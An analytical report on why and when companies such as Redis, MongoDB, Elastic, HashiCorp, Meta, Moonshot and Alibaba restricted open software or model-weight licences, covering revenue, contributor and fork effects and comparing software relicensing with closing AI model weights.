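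| Google (Android), March 2025 to January 2026 | To keep publishing each new version | Tablet version withheld, 2011 | Days for private development; new schedule confirmed four months after the first long delay | Mature system; own phones compete with partners' | Less duplicated work; stability | No |
| Meta, April 2026 | General support for openness, no commitment to release everything | Letter on being "careful", July 2025 | No formal notice | Weak Llama 4, heavy spending on AI | Safety, given a month later | Partial, August and October 2026 |
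| Moonshot, July 2026 | None known | Branding rule, July 2025 | Terms came with the weights | Fast-growing start-up, short of computing capacity | None in the licence | No |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | Open models in "developer-friendly sizes" | Top models withheld from late 2025 | Press reports days earlier | Owns China's largest cloud business | None known | Does not apply |

### Which signs came first

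A paid version of the same product usually came first. The company behind Redis was selling access to the database 11 years before it changed the core's licence, and MongoDB launched Atlas 28 months before it adopted the SSPL. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. Meta reversed the order and opened its paid developer tier three months after it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Paid versions are common because a company that gives its software away needs something else to sell. A paid version is therefore weak evidence that the company will restrict the free one, and almost no evidence of when.

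Restrictions on add-ons also came early. Redis tightened the licence of its modules five years and seven months before it changed the licence of its core. Elastic's add-ons were closed by early 2018, three years before its licence change. Elastic then published their code, so users could reasonably have thought it was becoming more open. Moonshot had no add-ons to restrict, but its branding rule for K2 similarly introduced a mild condition a year before the stricter one.

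Changes in wording came later and were more useful. Sixteen months before it relicensed, Redis stopped promising that its core would always stay under the BSD licence. Just over eight months before Muse Spark, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. But Alibaba said in April 2026 that it would reserve its most capable models for paying customers, and four months later it published the weights of one of them. Someone who watched only for narrower wording would have anticipated the changes at Redis and Meta, missed those at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, and been wrong about Alibaba.

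Firm promises were no better as a guide, since Elastic and Redis made the firmest ones and broke them. In *Stop maligning commercial open source, start helping it*, Riehle writes that he would not rely on a chief executive's promise never to relicense. He argues that investors expect a return and tend to stay longer than executives. His advice is good for users, but it doesn't excuse a company that made the promise to win their trust.

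Some of the changes came after new leaders arrived. Sanfilippo stopped running Redis three years and nine months before the company relicensed it, and Wang joined Meta less than a year before it released Muse Spark. *A license to trust* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023) quotes Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, who wondered whether HashiCorp would have changed its licence if its co-founder Mitchell Hashimoto had remained chief executive. But founders still held senior posts at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, and they defended the new licences themselves. At Alibaba, the resignation of several senior members of the Qwen team in early 2026 again led to worries that the company would turn away from open models, but that summer it published its largest one yet.

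A change of owner may matter more. Vaughan-Nichols recalls that Oracle closed the code of the Solaris operating system after taking over Sun Microsystems. Sun's outside contributors had signed over their copyright, so Oracle controlled all of it.

These projects were often developed privately throughout, so private development gave little indication of when a change would come. Google had always built most of Android privately, though it moved the remaining public development in-house nine months before it announced the twice-yearly schedule. Riehle (2023), in *The Future of the Open Source Definition*, notes that companies usually keep their plans for such projects secret from competitors. He considers contributor agreements and a lack of outside participation "clear signs of commercial intentions".

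Those two signs fit some of the cases. CHAOSS, a group that studies the health of open-source projects, found in *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025) that Elastic's employees consistently wrote more than 95% of the lines added to Elasticsearch. Terraform had only two outside contributors in the year before its licence change, and they contributed very little. But Redis had neither sign. Its core had no contributor agreement, and in the year before the change about a dozen people at other companies made almost twice as many commits (recorded code changes) as Redis's own staff.

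Joe Duffy, chief executive of Pulumi, a competitor to HashiCorp's Terraform, said on a web forum that HashiCorp had never accepted Pulumi's fixes for its Terraform plug-ins. He took this as proof that HashiCorp had long ago lost its open-source character. His complaint is weak evidence that a licence change was coming, because he runs a rival and HashiCorp left those plug-ins under an open-source licence.

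A competitor's licence change can be a more immediate sign that a firm will change its own. Elastic and Redis adopted the licence MongoDB had written, and HashiCorp cited earlier changes in its announcement. Imitation was faster among AI developers. Alibaba published its large model 16 days after Moonshot published K3. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba's licence also requires attribution above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the same thresholds as Moonshot's branding rule.

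Users had little time to prepare once a company had decided. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, reported on 3 August that Alibaba would publish the weights the following week. On 7 August, five days before the release, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported the plan to charge large commercial users. Alibaba's short notice mattered less than MongoDB's lack of notice, because nobody yet depended on Alibaba's open version, while many businesses were already running MongoDB and waiting for its next security fix.

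### Whether maturity explains the timing

Riehle argues that a software company tends to relicense once its product is established. A young company has an unproven product and few customers, so it benefits most from the free distribution and goodwill that an open licence brings, while venture capitalists pay for development. Once the product sells reliably, free distribution adds less and the investors' wish for a return matters more. In 2023 he called the move to a non-compete licence "a foregone conclusion" for products of this kind.

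Riehle (2023), in *Let’s celebrate relicensing from an open source to a proprietary license*, describes the change as a milestone that signals a product has proved itself, not as a failure. He expects large rivals to fork the last open version if the company has judged correctly, and the open project to fade with few people caring if it has not.

This account does not say how long a product takes to mature, so its supporters can always answer that a company still using an open licence has not reached that point yet. A fairer test is whether the product was widely used when the company changed its terms, and whether the company needed less goodwill by then.

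MongoDB's database and HashiCorp's Terraform were each about nine years old and widely used when the companies changed their licences, and neither company has gone back to an open-source licence. Vaughan-Nichols put HashiCorp's stock-market value at $5.61 billion the day after its announcement, so the company was well established, though investors were still waiting for a profit. Going public may be a more useful marker than maturity because its date is known. MongoDB changed its licence 12 months after listing its shares, HashiCorp after 20 months and Elastic after 27. China Economic Review describes Moonshot as heading for a listing too.

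Elastic was also mature in 2021, when it was worth almost $14 billion by Vaughan-Nichols's account, but it later wanted the open-source label back to attract developers of AI applications. A company's need for goodwill can evidently return when its market changes. Riehle did not allow for this in 2023, when he expected projects owned by a single company to become less and less open.

Redis was 15 years old when its licence changed in 2024, so the product's maturity alone does not explain why the company waited so long. Even with a mature product, the company still depended on outside engineers and needed their goodwill. Nearly all of them left after the change. The company either misjudged how much it needed them or accepted losing them in return for keeping its later work from hosting companies.

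Google had no venture capitalists waiting for a return, so Riehle's account applies only loosely to Android. By 2025 manufacturers depended on Android and were unlikely to leave over delayed source code. But Google had also withheld the tablet version in 2011, when it was new to that market and could have benefited from outside help. It withheld that code because the product was unfinished, which is the opposite of what Riehle describes.

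Meta is the clearest exception to Riehle's account. Llama 4 had disappointed developers, so Meta needed more goodwill when it closed its next model, Muse Spark. Muse Spark may have had better commercial prospects, and Meta may no longer have needed Llama's users, but that would make expected sales the cause. Riehle's account depends on the product being mature, and a new model with few paying customers is not.

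Meta's partial return to open weights fits his reasoning better. The company published weights again to win developers back from Chinese models. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported that developers could download them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. Meta gave up exclusive control of a model that was no longer its best and kept its stronger models to sell.

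Moonshot went through Riehle's whole sequence within about three years of its founding. Its first Kimi model was closed, but it published the weights of later ones, which made it well known to American programmers, and then asked large hosts to pay. Alibaba, already large and established, moved in the other direction and opened a top model, probably because of competition from Moonshot. Investors' demands and competition thus explain the timing of the AI cases better than a product's age does.

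Riehle has since become less certain that relicensing is inevitable. In his 2025 post, based on interviews with software companies, he identified two other strategies. Some companies intend to stay open source and compete through their trademarks, quality and speed, while others start with a non-compete licence so that they never have to withdraw an open one. He also expected some mature company to eventually stop offering any free version.

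### What the stated reasons would require

The four software companies' conduct fits a wish for payment or less competition better than a wish for more contributions. None of them exempted hosts that contribute, as a company that objected only to hosts giving nothing back could have done. HashiCorp complained about vendors that made no "material contributions", but its licence bars a competing service however much code the competitor contributes. The complaint that hosts give nothing back was weakest at Redis, where the hosts' engineers had recently done much of the development work. All four companies were willing to sell commercial licences, at least to some hosts.

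Moonshot comes closest to acting like a company that wants only a fair share from hosts, though its licence gives no reason for the condition. It lets small hosts use K3 without a separate agreement and has worked with larger ones. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* counted at least ten outside providers of K3, several of which run the model on their own machines. One of them, Together AI, will also host Moonshot's future open-weight models, an arrangement Moonshot would hardly have made if it wanted to eliminate rival hosts.

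Wallstreetcn observed that most providers charged close to Moonshot's own price, even though their hardware costs must differ. It found no evidence that Moonshot had set those prices. If contracts later show that it did, Moonshot would be protecting its own sales as well as collecting a share of its partners' sales.

The complaint about freeriding extends beyond hosting. All Things Open reports a speaker as saying that Intel's leadership had turned away from open source because competitors were benefiting from Intel's work. He compared this to parents who refuse to pay school taxes once their own children have graduated. The comparison also has some force against MongoDB, Elastic and the others, since free distribution helped them grow. But it is not entirely fair to them, because they did not stop others from using the versions they had already released.

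Google and Redis cited engineering convenience, but that doesn't fully explain their decisions. Google could have stopped the duplicated work and still published finished code as soon as it was ready, yet it held back a version that was already on Pixel phones. Redis could have merged its separate editions without changing the licence.

MongoDB and HashiCorp both justified the change partly by how much they spent on development. If they had mainly wanted to spread this cost, they could have invited others to share the work, for example by handing the project to a neutral foundation. Neither did, because they would have lost the control that made the product valuable to them. HashiCorp's choice of licence is still some evidence that its argument about cost was sincere. Unlike MongoDB, it limited its exclusive rights to four years per version, which gave it time to recover its spending before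 letting everyone use the result.

Meta is the only one of these companies that gave safety as a main reason. If that reason were sincere, Meta would have tried to make its models safe enough to publish and released them once they passed its tests. It did both with Muse Spark Open, which supports Wang's explanation. But the licence's revenue limit has no safety purpose, since a small company or a lone criminal can still download the weights. According to Kitson, Wang cited performance as well as security for keeping Muse Wonder closed, and Meta can also charge more for a better model.

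Meta also said in October that publishing weights helps safety research across the field. That benefit existed in April too, so Meta must have thought then that the risks or the commercial costs outweighed it. If Meta gives Muse Wonder similar safety training and publishes it after it passes the same tests, the safety explanation will look stronger, but if the model passes and stays closed, commercial reasons will be more likely.

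### Restricted products with an open label

Critics accused several companies of "open washing", or presenting a restricted product as open. Foster writes that many vendors kept calling their projects open after relicensing, which could mislead people into thinking nothing had changed. She sees companies that want open source's good reputation without committing to its freedoms. Brock used the same term for HashiCorp's statements about its new licence, though she did not think the company's founders had planned from the start to lure users in and then change the terms.

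The charge fits Elastic, which used the label "free and open", and Meta, which called Llama open source for years. It is a weaker fit for MongoDB and Redis, which conceded the point, and for Moonshot, which calls K3 "open weight".

Alibaba's label was the least accurate of the recent ones. Qwen's announcement of 15 August described the whole Qwen3.8 series as open source and said that every business could freely download, deploy and use it. That was true of the 27-billion-parameter model, which is under Apache 2.0, but big hosts and makers of work assistants need a separate licence to use the largest model. Chinese companies and media often use "open source" for any model with published weights, so Alibaba may not have meant to mislead, but a host that relied on the announcement could still have broken the licence.

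The companies usually answer that they published their terms and that most users, who run the software only for themselves, lost nothing. Some defenders add that ordinary developers don't care how anyone defines open source. RedMonk agrees that developers think mostly about the software they are using that day, but argues that the definition can still matter, just as climate change matters whether or not citizens care about it.

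Riehle defends the companies on different grounds. He argues that users had a right to complain only if a company had promised to stay open forever and presented itself as working for the public good rather than profit. Few companies would meet both conditions. But the second seems unnecessary, because a business can openly seek profit and still mislead people with a specific promise. Under the first condition alone, users of Elastic and Redis had a fair complaint, and users of HashiCorp had a weaker one.

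He also partly blames the Open Source Initiative. He thinks it should approve a licence strong enough to discourage the largest cloud companies from hosting a product, so that vendors could protect themselves and remain open source. He thinks the AGPL already does this but that vendors have been frightened into doubting it. MongoDB's experience is evidence against this, since the company used the AGPL for years and concluded that it did not deter hosts. But its attempt to get the SSPL approved shows that at least one company tried to keep the open-source label legitimately.

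### Companies that stayed open

These cases can make relicensing look more common than it is. Foster counts about 18 projects relicensed by vendors since 2018, so a company that relicensed several products can appear more than once. At the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2025, a speaker who had worked for several small companies said that he and others had tried to count relicensings and found few.

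The count also has no matching list of projects that stayed open, so it cannot show what share of vendors relicense. It grew out of a request for examples, preserved in *List of open source projects that have been relicensed*. People suggested existing lists and projects they remembered, such as HashiCorp's and the programming toolkit Akka, and CHAOSS turned the replies into a dataset. This is a sensible way to find cases to study, but it probably favours well-known companies.

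The pressure is also uneven. Riehle writes in *Free-to-Use, Unless You Are a Cloud Provider (The New Strategy?)* that the companies that ran into licensing trouble sold components for other people's applications, as MongoDB and the data-streaming company Confluent do. The useful comparison is therefore with companies whose products rivals could easily host or resell.

Some firms kept an open-source licence. Grafana moved its charting tool from Apache 2.0 to the AGPL, which is stricter but still open source. Pulumi was still open source when HashiCorp changed its licence, and Duffy used the occasion to criticise his competitor. Grafana and Pulumi also sell hosted services, so they showed the same early sign of a licence change as MongoDB and HashiCorp. Grafana's stricter terms could also have looked like a first step towards a non-compete licence.

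DeepSeek is the closest comparison among AI developers because it sells access to its own models and competes with hosts that can offer the same weights. Forkast describes DeepSeek's licence as royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. DeepSeek showed signs of commercial pressure in August 2026, when it sharply raised the peak-hour price of its own service, but it did not follow Moonshot in charging hosts.

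Other companies kept the licence but gave outsiders less. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, restricted access to its source code, according to Geerling's *Corporate Open Source is Dead*. Oracle, SUSE and CIQ responded by forming an alliance to maintain alternatives. Outsiders had some warning at Puppet, which had come under a new owner, and at Linkerd, whose maintainers all worked for one company. These signs were good reason to worry about both projects, though neither changed its licence.

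The signs therefore seem more useful for identifying companies that might reduce access than for predicting how or when they will do it. To measure each sign's reliability, researchers would need to start with a list of company-owned open-source projects from, say, 2018, including those that have drawn no complaints since. They could record which projects had paid versions, restricted add-ons or weakening promises, then compare how many in each group later changed their terms.

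## What the firms gained and lost

The software companies restricted their licences to earn more from their products and keep rivals from profiting from them. Their public accounts don't show whether this worked. The losses are somewhat easier to see, especially at Redis, where every regular outside contributor stopped contributing within six months.

### Revenue before and after

In RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), Rachel Stephens looked for a financial effect of leaving an open-source licence. She found four companies that had done so and also published their accounts: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and the data-streaming company Confluent. For each, she charted revenue, stock-market value and net income over time and marked the date of the licence change.

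The firms' revenue kept rising after they changed licences, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's stock-market value grew enormously and Elastic's grew moderately, while HashiCorp's fell. None of the four firms was profitable when Stephens wrote. She found no clear link between leaving an open-source licence and becoming more valuable.

The sample is even smaller than it looks, because Confluent changed its licence in December 2018 but did not list its shares until June 2021, and so has no public figures from before the change. RedMonk disclosed that the other three firms were its clients, though its finding is not favourable to them.

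Stephens warned that many other decisions and market conditions also affected the results, and that nobody can know how the companies would have done under their old licences. Foster still took her work as a sign that relicensing does not bring the financial benefits companies want. The charts don't support that conclusion. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so a steady rate may be an achievement. Suppose a company growing at 50% a year would have slowed to 30% because hosts were taking its customers, and a new licence kept it at 45%. Its chart would show a slight slowdown, even though the licence had added 15 percentage points. A company in a booming market could also keep growing while its new licence drove customers away.

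Newer results add evidence but do not settle the question. MongoDB's revenue was $781.7 million in the quarter to October 2026, up 24% on a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026). That is about 12 times its revenue in the quarter when it adopted the SSPL, though accounting rules changed in between. MongoDB also made a net profit of about $61 million, so Stephens's observation that none of the companies made money no longer holds for it.

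The later success of Atlas, MongoDB's hosted service, is weak evidence that the SSPL helped the company, because Atlas was already gaining share before the licence change. Atlas also has not consistently outgrown the software that customers run themselves, which the SSPL might be expected to help less. Atlas grew by 29% in the latest quarter and Enterprise Advanced and other products by only 10%, but in the quarter before, the second group grew by 36%, faster than Atlas (Wheatley, 2026, *MongoDB beats expectations but its stock tanks on slower growth rate*).

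Elastic is growing more slowly. StockStory's *Elastic’s (NYSE:ESTC) Q2 CY2026* (2026) reported revenue of $478.1 million for the quarter to July 2026, up 15.1%, and an operating loss equal to 4.9% of revenue. The company expected revenue of about $2 billion for the full year. By then Elastic had offered the AGPL for almost two years, so these figures reflect both the restriction and the return to an open-source licence.

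HashiCorp's growth more than halved between the quarter to April 2023 and the quarter to October. The company had already forecast weak sales before it announced the new licence in August, so the licence probably didn't cause most of the slowdown, but it didn't prevent it either. The long-term effects on sales are hard to measure because HashiCorp has been part of IBM since February 2025 and no longer publishes separate accounts, and Redis is a private company.

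An event study could isolate the effect of the licence change better than a revenue chart. Researchers would compare how each company's shares moved on the day of the announcement with how similar companies' shares moved, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of what the change was worth. No such study of these companies appears to exist. It would cover only three announcements, because Confluent was private when it relicensed and Redis still is. It would also measure what investors expected, which may differ from what the companies gained. News about a company's results can easily hide the effect of a licence. MongoDB's shares fell by more than 9% in late trading after its latest results, according to Wheatley, because growth had slowed from 30% to 24%.

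### Who kept writing the code

The effect on contributors is better documented. Foster counted commits in the main public repositories of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis and of their forks. She identified each person's employer from their GitHub profile or email address, then filled many of the gaps by searching LinkedIn and asking people involved in the projects. Because searching by hand takes so long, she did it only for people with at least ten commits in the period, or five in the smaller projects. They appear in the table as regular contributors.

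| Project | Period | Company's regular contributors | Their share of added lines | Regular outside contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Year before | 67 | 96% | 3 |
| Elasticsearch | Year after | 65 | 96% | 2 |
| Terraform | Year before | 21 | 93% | 2 |
| Terraform | Year after | 24 | 90% | 2 |
| Redis | Year before | 6 | 80% | 12 |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 | 75% | 0 |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few regular outside contributors to lose. Redis had twelve, who made 54% of all commits in the year before the licence change, while the company's own regular contributors made 28%. (Foster refers to 12 companies in her discussion, but her table counts 12 people.) However, Redis staff wrote most of the lines added that year, partly because of a few very large changes.

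Redis's staff made 154 commits in the six months after the change, almost as many as the 164 they had made in the whole year before. Foster's percentages still imply that total commits fell by about 30% from their earlier pace. This is the clearest loss for any of the companies, though six months is a short period and Redis later rehired Sanfilippo.

Most of the people who left went to Valkey. In its first six months the fork had 29 regular contributors from 10 companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) counted 52 from 13 companies over the full first year, 22 of whom had contributed to Redis. Valkey had therefore recruited 30 regular contributors who were new to the code.

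OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in its first year. None had contributed to Terraform. Employees of Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, the three firms that had promised full-time staff, wrote about 80% of the added lines, so the fork depends more on a few HashiCorp competitors than the number of organisations suggests.

In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the lines added, and only two outsiders contributed regularly. In the year to September 2024, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 63% and six outsiders wrote 11%, though one engineer at the hosting company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of the outsiders' lines. Amazon had some experience to draw on, since five of its employees had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change.

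Earlier successful forks, such as the office software LibreOffice and the database MariaDB, usually had people from the original project behind them. OpenSearch and OpenTofu suggest that a fork can last without many of those people if companies with a commercial interest pay for the work.

Commit counts leave out planning, code review, answering users' questions and work in a project's other repositories. Line counts can also mislead. Google's staff added 41% of Valkey's new lines in its first six months, but more than half of those lines came from two formatting changes. Foster chose these three projects because they had lasting forks, so the results are not evidence of what usually happens after a company relicenses.

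*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compared the year before relicensing with the year after for MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and the companies' own staff made most of the commits in both years. Some core contributors became less active, but the most active outsiders did not leave in large numbers. The researchers suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth.

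Their sample does not include Redis, which explains much of why their findings differ from Foster's most striking result. A company that writes nearly all its own code has few outside contributors to lose when it restricts the licence, while one that relies on its competitors' engineers can lose them quickly.

### How many users moved to the forks

Contributors are a tiny fraction of a program's users, and there is much less evidence about the rest. As rough measures of use, Foster took the number of GitHub stars, which people click to bookmark a project, and the number of copies people make of its repository. On these measures, people use both the original programs and their forks, and the originals have lost some users to the forks. The effect was stronger for OpenTofu and Valkey, which began in a neutral foundation, than for OpenSearch, which Amazon owned until September 2024.

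These measures can show which project is attracting developers' attention, but not which one businesses rely on. Starring a project takes little effort, and someone who starred Redis in 2015 may have stopped using it years ago. Most users of a hosted service also have no need to visit the project's repository, so customers of Amazon's search service may use OpenSearch every day without leaving any trace on GitHub.

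The fork's supporters publish larger numbers. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSearch Software Foundation Marks 1-Year Anniversary with Community Growth* (2025) reported that downloads had risen by 78% in a year. OpenSearch put the total at more than a billion and said it had climbed from 70th to 17th among the foundation's projects by contributor activity. These are promotional figures, and automated systems may download the same program many times a day. The growth is probably real, but it doesn't show OpenSearch's share of users without a comparable figure for Elasticsearch.

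In January 2025 CHAOSS thought it was too early to say whether the forks or the original projects had succeeded or failed. The forks have since lasted long enough to rule out a quick collapse. None of the original products has ended up like XFree86, which supplied the graphical display on many Linux computers. After its licence changed in 2004, companies and developers backed a fork called X.org, and XFree86 eventually lost its community.

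Surveying businesses about what they used before the licence change, what they use now and why they moved would give much better evidence. It would also separate customers who left because of the licence from those who left over price or features.

### A break-even example

A company can gain sales from hosts and still lose money by relicensing. In an invented example, rival hosts earn $200 million a year selling access to a company's free database, and the company has sales of $300 million. It keeps 70% of its sales after the direct costs of serving customers.

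The company bans competing hosting. Some of the hosts' customers move to its own service, bringing it 10% of the hosts' sales, or $20 million. At a 70% margin, this adds $14 million to its profit. But some of its existing customers leave, perhaps because their policies require open-source software, and it loses 3% of its own sales, or $9 million. This reduces its profit by $6.3 million, leaving a net gain of $7.7 million a year.

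If the hosts fork the last open version, most of their customers can stay where they are. The company then wins only 2% of the hosts' sales, or $4 million, which adds $2.8 million to its profit. It still loses $6.3 million from its own customers, so closing the product reduces its profit by $3.5 million a year. A good fork may also make it easier for the company's own customers to leave, as in the last row of the table.

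| Invented case | Profit gained from hosts | Profit lost from own customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fork | $14.0 million | $6.3 million | $7.7 million gain |
| Fork | $2.8 million | $6.3 million | $3.5 million loss |
| Fork, and 5% of own sales lost | $2.8 million | $10.5 million | $7.7 million loss |

The company breaks even when it wins as many dollars of sales as it loses, because the margin is the same on both. Here it loses $9 million, so it must win 4.5% of the hosts' $200 million.

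The required share falls as the hosts' business grows. If the hosts earned $600 million instead, the company would need only 1.5% of it. This helps explain Redis's decision if, as Redis said, most commercial sales of its database went through the largest cloud providers. Neither Redis nor the hosts have published the figures needed to check this.

The 3% loss of customers is also a guess, and it may be too high for some products. Mitchell (2021), in *You Can Still Use the Software*, argues that these licence changes almost certainly don't matter to anyone who doesn't work for a cloud platform. That is true of what most businesses may do under the licences, but some customers leave for other reasons. Banon admitted that Elastic lost companies that use only open-source software. Others may worry that the terms will change again, even if the current change doesn't affect them.

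The example omits the work of outside contributors. If the company had to spend $1.8 million a year on engineers to replace them, it would need to win about 5.8% of the hosts' sales to break even. The example also omits fees from hosts that agree to pay, as Microsoft did with Redis. Those fees could be very profitable, since the host would pay most of the cost of serving customers.

### Why Elastic and Redis restored an open-source option

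A company has less to lose by returning to an open-source licence once a fork is established. Suppose the invented company adds the AGPL as an option after the hosts have moved to their fork. Few hosts return, because they have invested in their own product, so the company gives up perhaps half of the $2.8 million it was gaining. If it wins back a third of the customers it lost, it recovers $2.1 million and ends up $0.7 million ahead.

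Without a fork, the hosts would have more reason to return to the original product. The company would risk up to $14 million to recover at most $6.3 million.

| Company | Fork of its code | Main backers of the fork | Open-source option restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | OpenSearch | AWS | After about three and a half years |
| Redis | Valkey | AWS, Google and other large companies | After 13 months |
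| HashiCorp | OpenTofu | Smaller rivals | No |
| MongoDB | None of note | None | No |

This reasoning fits Elastic and Redis well. Both added the AGPL when their largest rivals already had forks to sell, and hoped to attract developers of AI applications. Redis had also lost more contributors than Elastic and returned to an open-source licence much sooner. In 2025 RedMonk's *OSS*, a commentary on these changes, called it implausible that Valkey had played no part in Redis's internal discussions, although Sanfilippo did not mention the fork in the post explaining the decision.

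Elastic and Redis added the AGPL largely to win users back, and both kept their other licences. Riehle had predicted that companies in this position would eventually adopt a strong copyleft licence, but he expected them to do it when revenue became more important than winning users, because businesses that dislike copyleft duties would then pay for another licence.

The explanation is less certain for MongoDB. It has no competing fork and its revenue is growing, so it may see little to gain from returning to the AGPL, but it may also have little to lose. RedMonk points out that AWS launched Amazon DocumentDB in January 2019, less than three months after MongoDB adopted the SSPL. AWS must have started building it while MongoDB was still under the AGPL, which suggests that the AGPL was already enough to keep AWS away from the code. If so, MongoDB gained little against its most important rival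 by adopting the SSPL, and would lose less by returning to the AGPL than the invented example suggests.

RedMonk, which had both AWS and MongoDB as customers, acknowledged that the AGPL might not deter Chinese cloud companies. MongoDB also had to consider other hosts, including any that ran its database unmodified and so had no obligations under the AGPL. MongoDB's position may change as large cloud companies jointly develop the open-source DocumentDB. A compatible substitute can help hosts keep their customers, much as a fork would, and hosts committed to it would have less reason to return to MongoDB's code.

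HashiCorp is a more serious problem for the explanation because it has kept its restrictive licence despite a lasting fork, first as an independent company and then under IBM. The difference may be who backs the fork. AWS and Google can sell search and database services without the original products. Spacelift, env0 and Scalr built their businesses around Terraform and would probably offer its latest version again if HashiCorp let them, which could help the rivals the licence was meant to hold back. IBM may also have reasons it has not made public.

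Elastic added the AGPL more than three years after OpenSearch appeared, so the fork alone did not prompt its return to open source. Sanfilippo argued for the AGPL inside Redis soon after he rejoined, and without him the company might have waited longer. With only two returns to compare, it is hard to separate the influence of particular people from that of the forks. It would help to know how many customers each company lost, and how many came back after it added the AGPL.

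Meta partly reversed course in about six months, faster than either company, even though Llama had no established fork. Model weights are harder to fork than code because few outsiders can afford to continue the training, but developers could switch to Chinese open-weight models instead. Meta's partial reversal therefore suggests that a strong substitute can put pressure on a company even without an established fork.

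## How far the software precedent applies to model weights

When an AI developer closes its next model, outsiders are in much the same position as users of a relicensed database, in that they keep the old version but lose the new one. But an AI developer needs less cooperation to make the change than a software company does, outsiders can build less from an old model than from old code, and the model goes out of date much sooner. These differences mostly make it easier for an AI developer to close its models than it was for Elastic or Redis to restrict their code.

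### Fewer people can object

Meta cannot recall its published Llama weights, just as Elastic could not recall version 7.10 of Elasticsearch. Software and model weights differ more in whether outsiders can restrict the terms of the next version. Outsiders' copyleft code can stop a software company from changing its terms, but people who adapt an AI model produce a separate set of weights, which the original developer doesn't need for its next model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since updated) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. Making a derivative does not give its maker a say in what Alibaba trains or publishes next.

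Outsiders also do little of the work on the models themselves. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), an interview study, quotes a participant who saw "hardly any collaboration" between big companies on open models because they compete commercially. Another said that software projects can measure credit in lines of code, but that contributions of data, computing power and algorithms are so hard to separate that companies can barely negotiate how to divide profits. Redis lost engineers who had recently made more than half of its commits. A model developer has no similar group to lose, although it may lose the users, tools and publicity that made openness attractive to Moonshot and Meta.

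### Why a fork of a model is a weaker threat

OpenTofu began with a complete copy of Terraform, and nearly all of that code stayed useful, so its maintainers only had to fix it and add to it. People can also adapt old weights cheaply for a particular task, but developers usually train a new flagship model largely from scratch, so the maintainers of a fork would have to pay for that training themselves.

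Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training run would need about 4 million chip-hours and cost roughly $8 million. Epoch's more speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 11 times as high, which implies about $92 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a great deal to either sum. By comparison, the 13 engineers that OpenTofu's backers promised would cost about $3.3 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each.

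A group of large hosts could therefore afford to continue a model like K2.5, but they would have to spend the money again for each new generation, and they would start behind the closed models. AWS, by contrast, could keep OpenSearch useful by improving it gradually.

### Rivals as a substitute for forks

Competing open models put more pressure on an AI developer than a fork would. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). This ranking excludes businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*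 adds that publicly shared resources can make it easier for a customer to adopt a competing model later. A developer that closes its weights may therefore lose users faster than a database company that abandons its open-source licence.

However, rival models give users less security than a fork does. If AWS lost interest in OpenSearch, anyone could continue developing the latest Apache-licensed version. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, users would depend on another developer to publish a comparable one, and that developer would also be tempted to charge. A participant in the interview study thought start-ups were unlikely to open their models because "the model itself is all they have". Moonshot has so far been an exception, though it charges hosts in response to the same problem.

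Users also do not treat all open models as interchangeable. Lambert finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so Chinese models would not fully make up for the loss of an American one.

Companies that earn their money elsewhere may be a steadier source of open weights. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware reported that the signatories included chip-makers, server vendors and cloud operators, which can all sell more when models are free. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and other agent work. AWS rents out the machines that run such models, so Amazon can profit from Ergo without charging for it. But Zuckerberg made a similar case for Llama in 2024, when Meta earned its money from advertising, and Meta still kept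 its next flagship model closed. Other income supports open releases only as long as the company does not want to sell the model too.

### How far open models trail closed ones

What the Business Source License's four-year delay would mean for a model depends on how soon other open models catch up anyway. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, depending on what they measure.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
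|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, at release on 4 November 2026 | Benchmark index, best open model | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Benchmark index, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Benchmark index, best American open model | 177 days |
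| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
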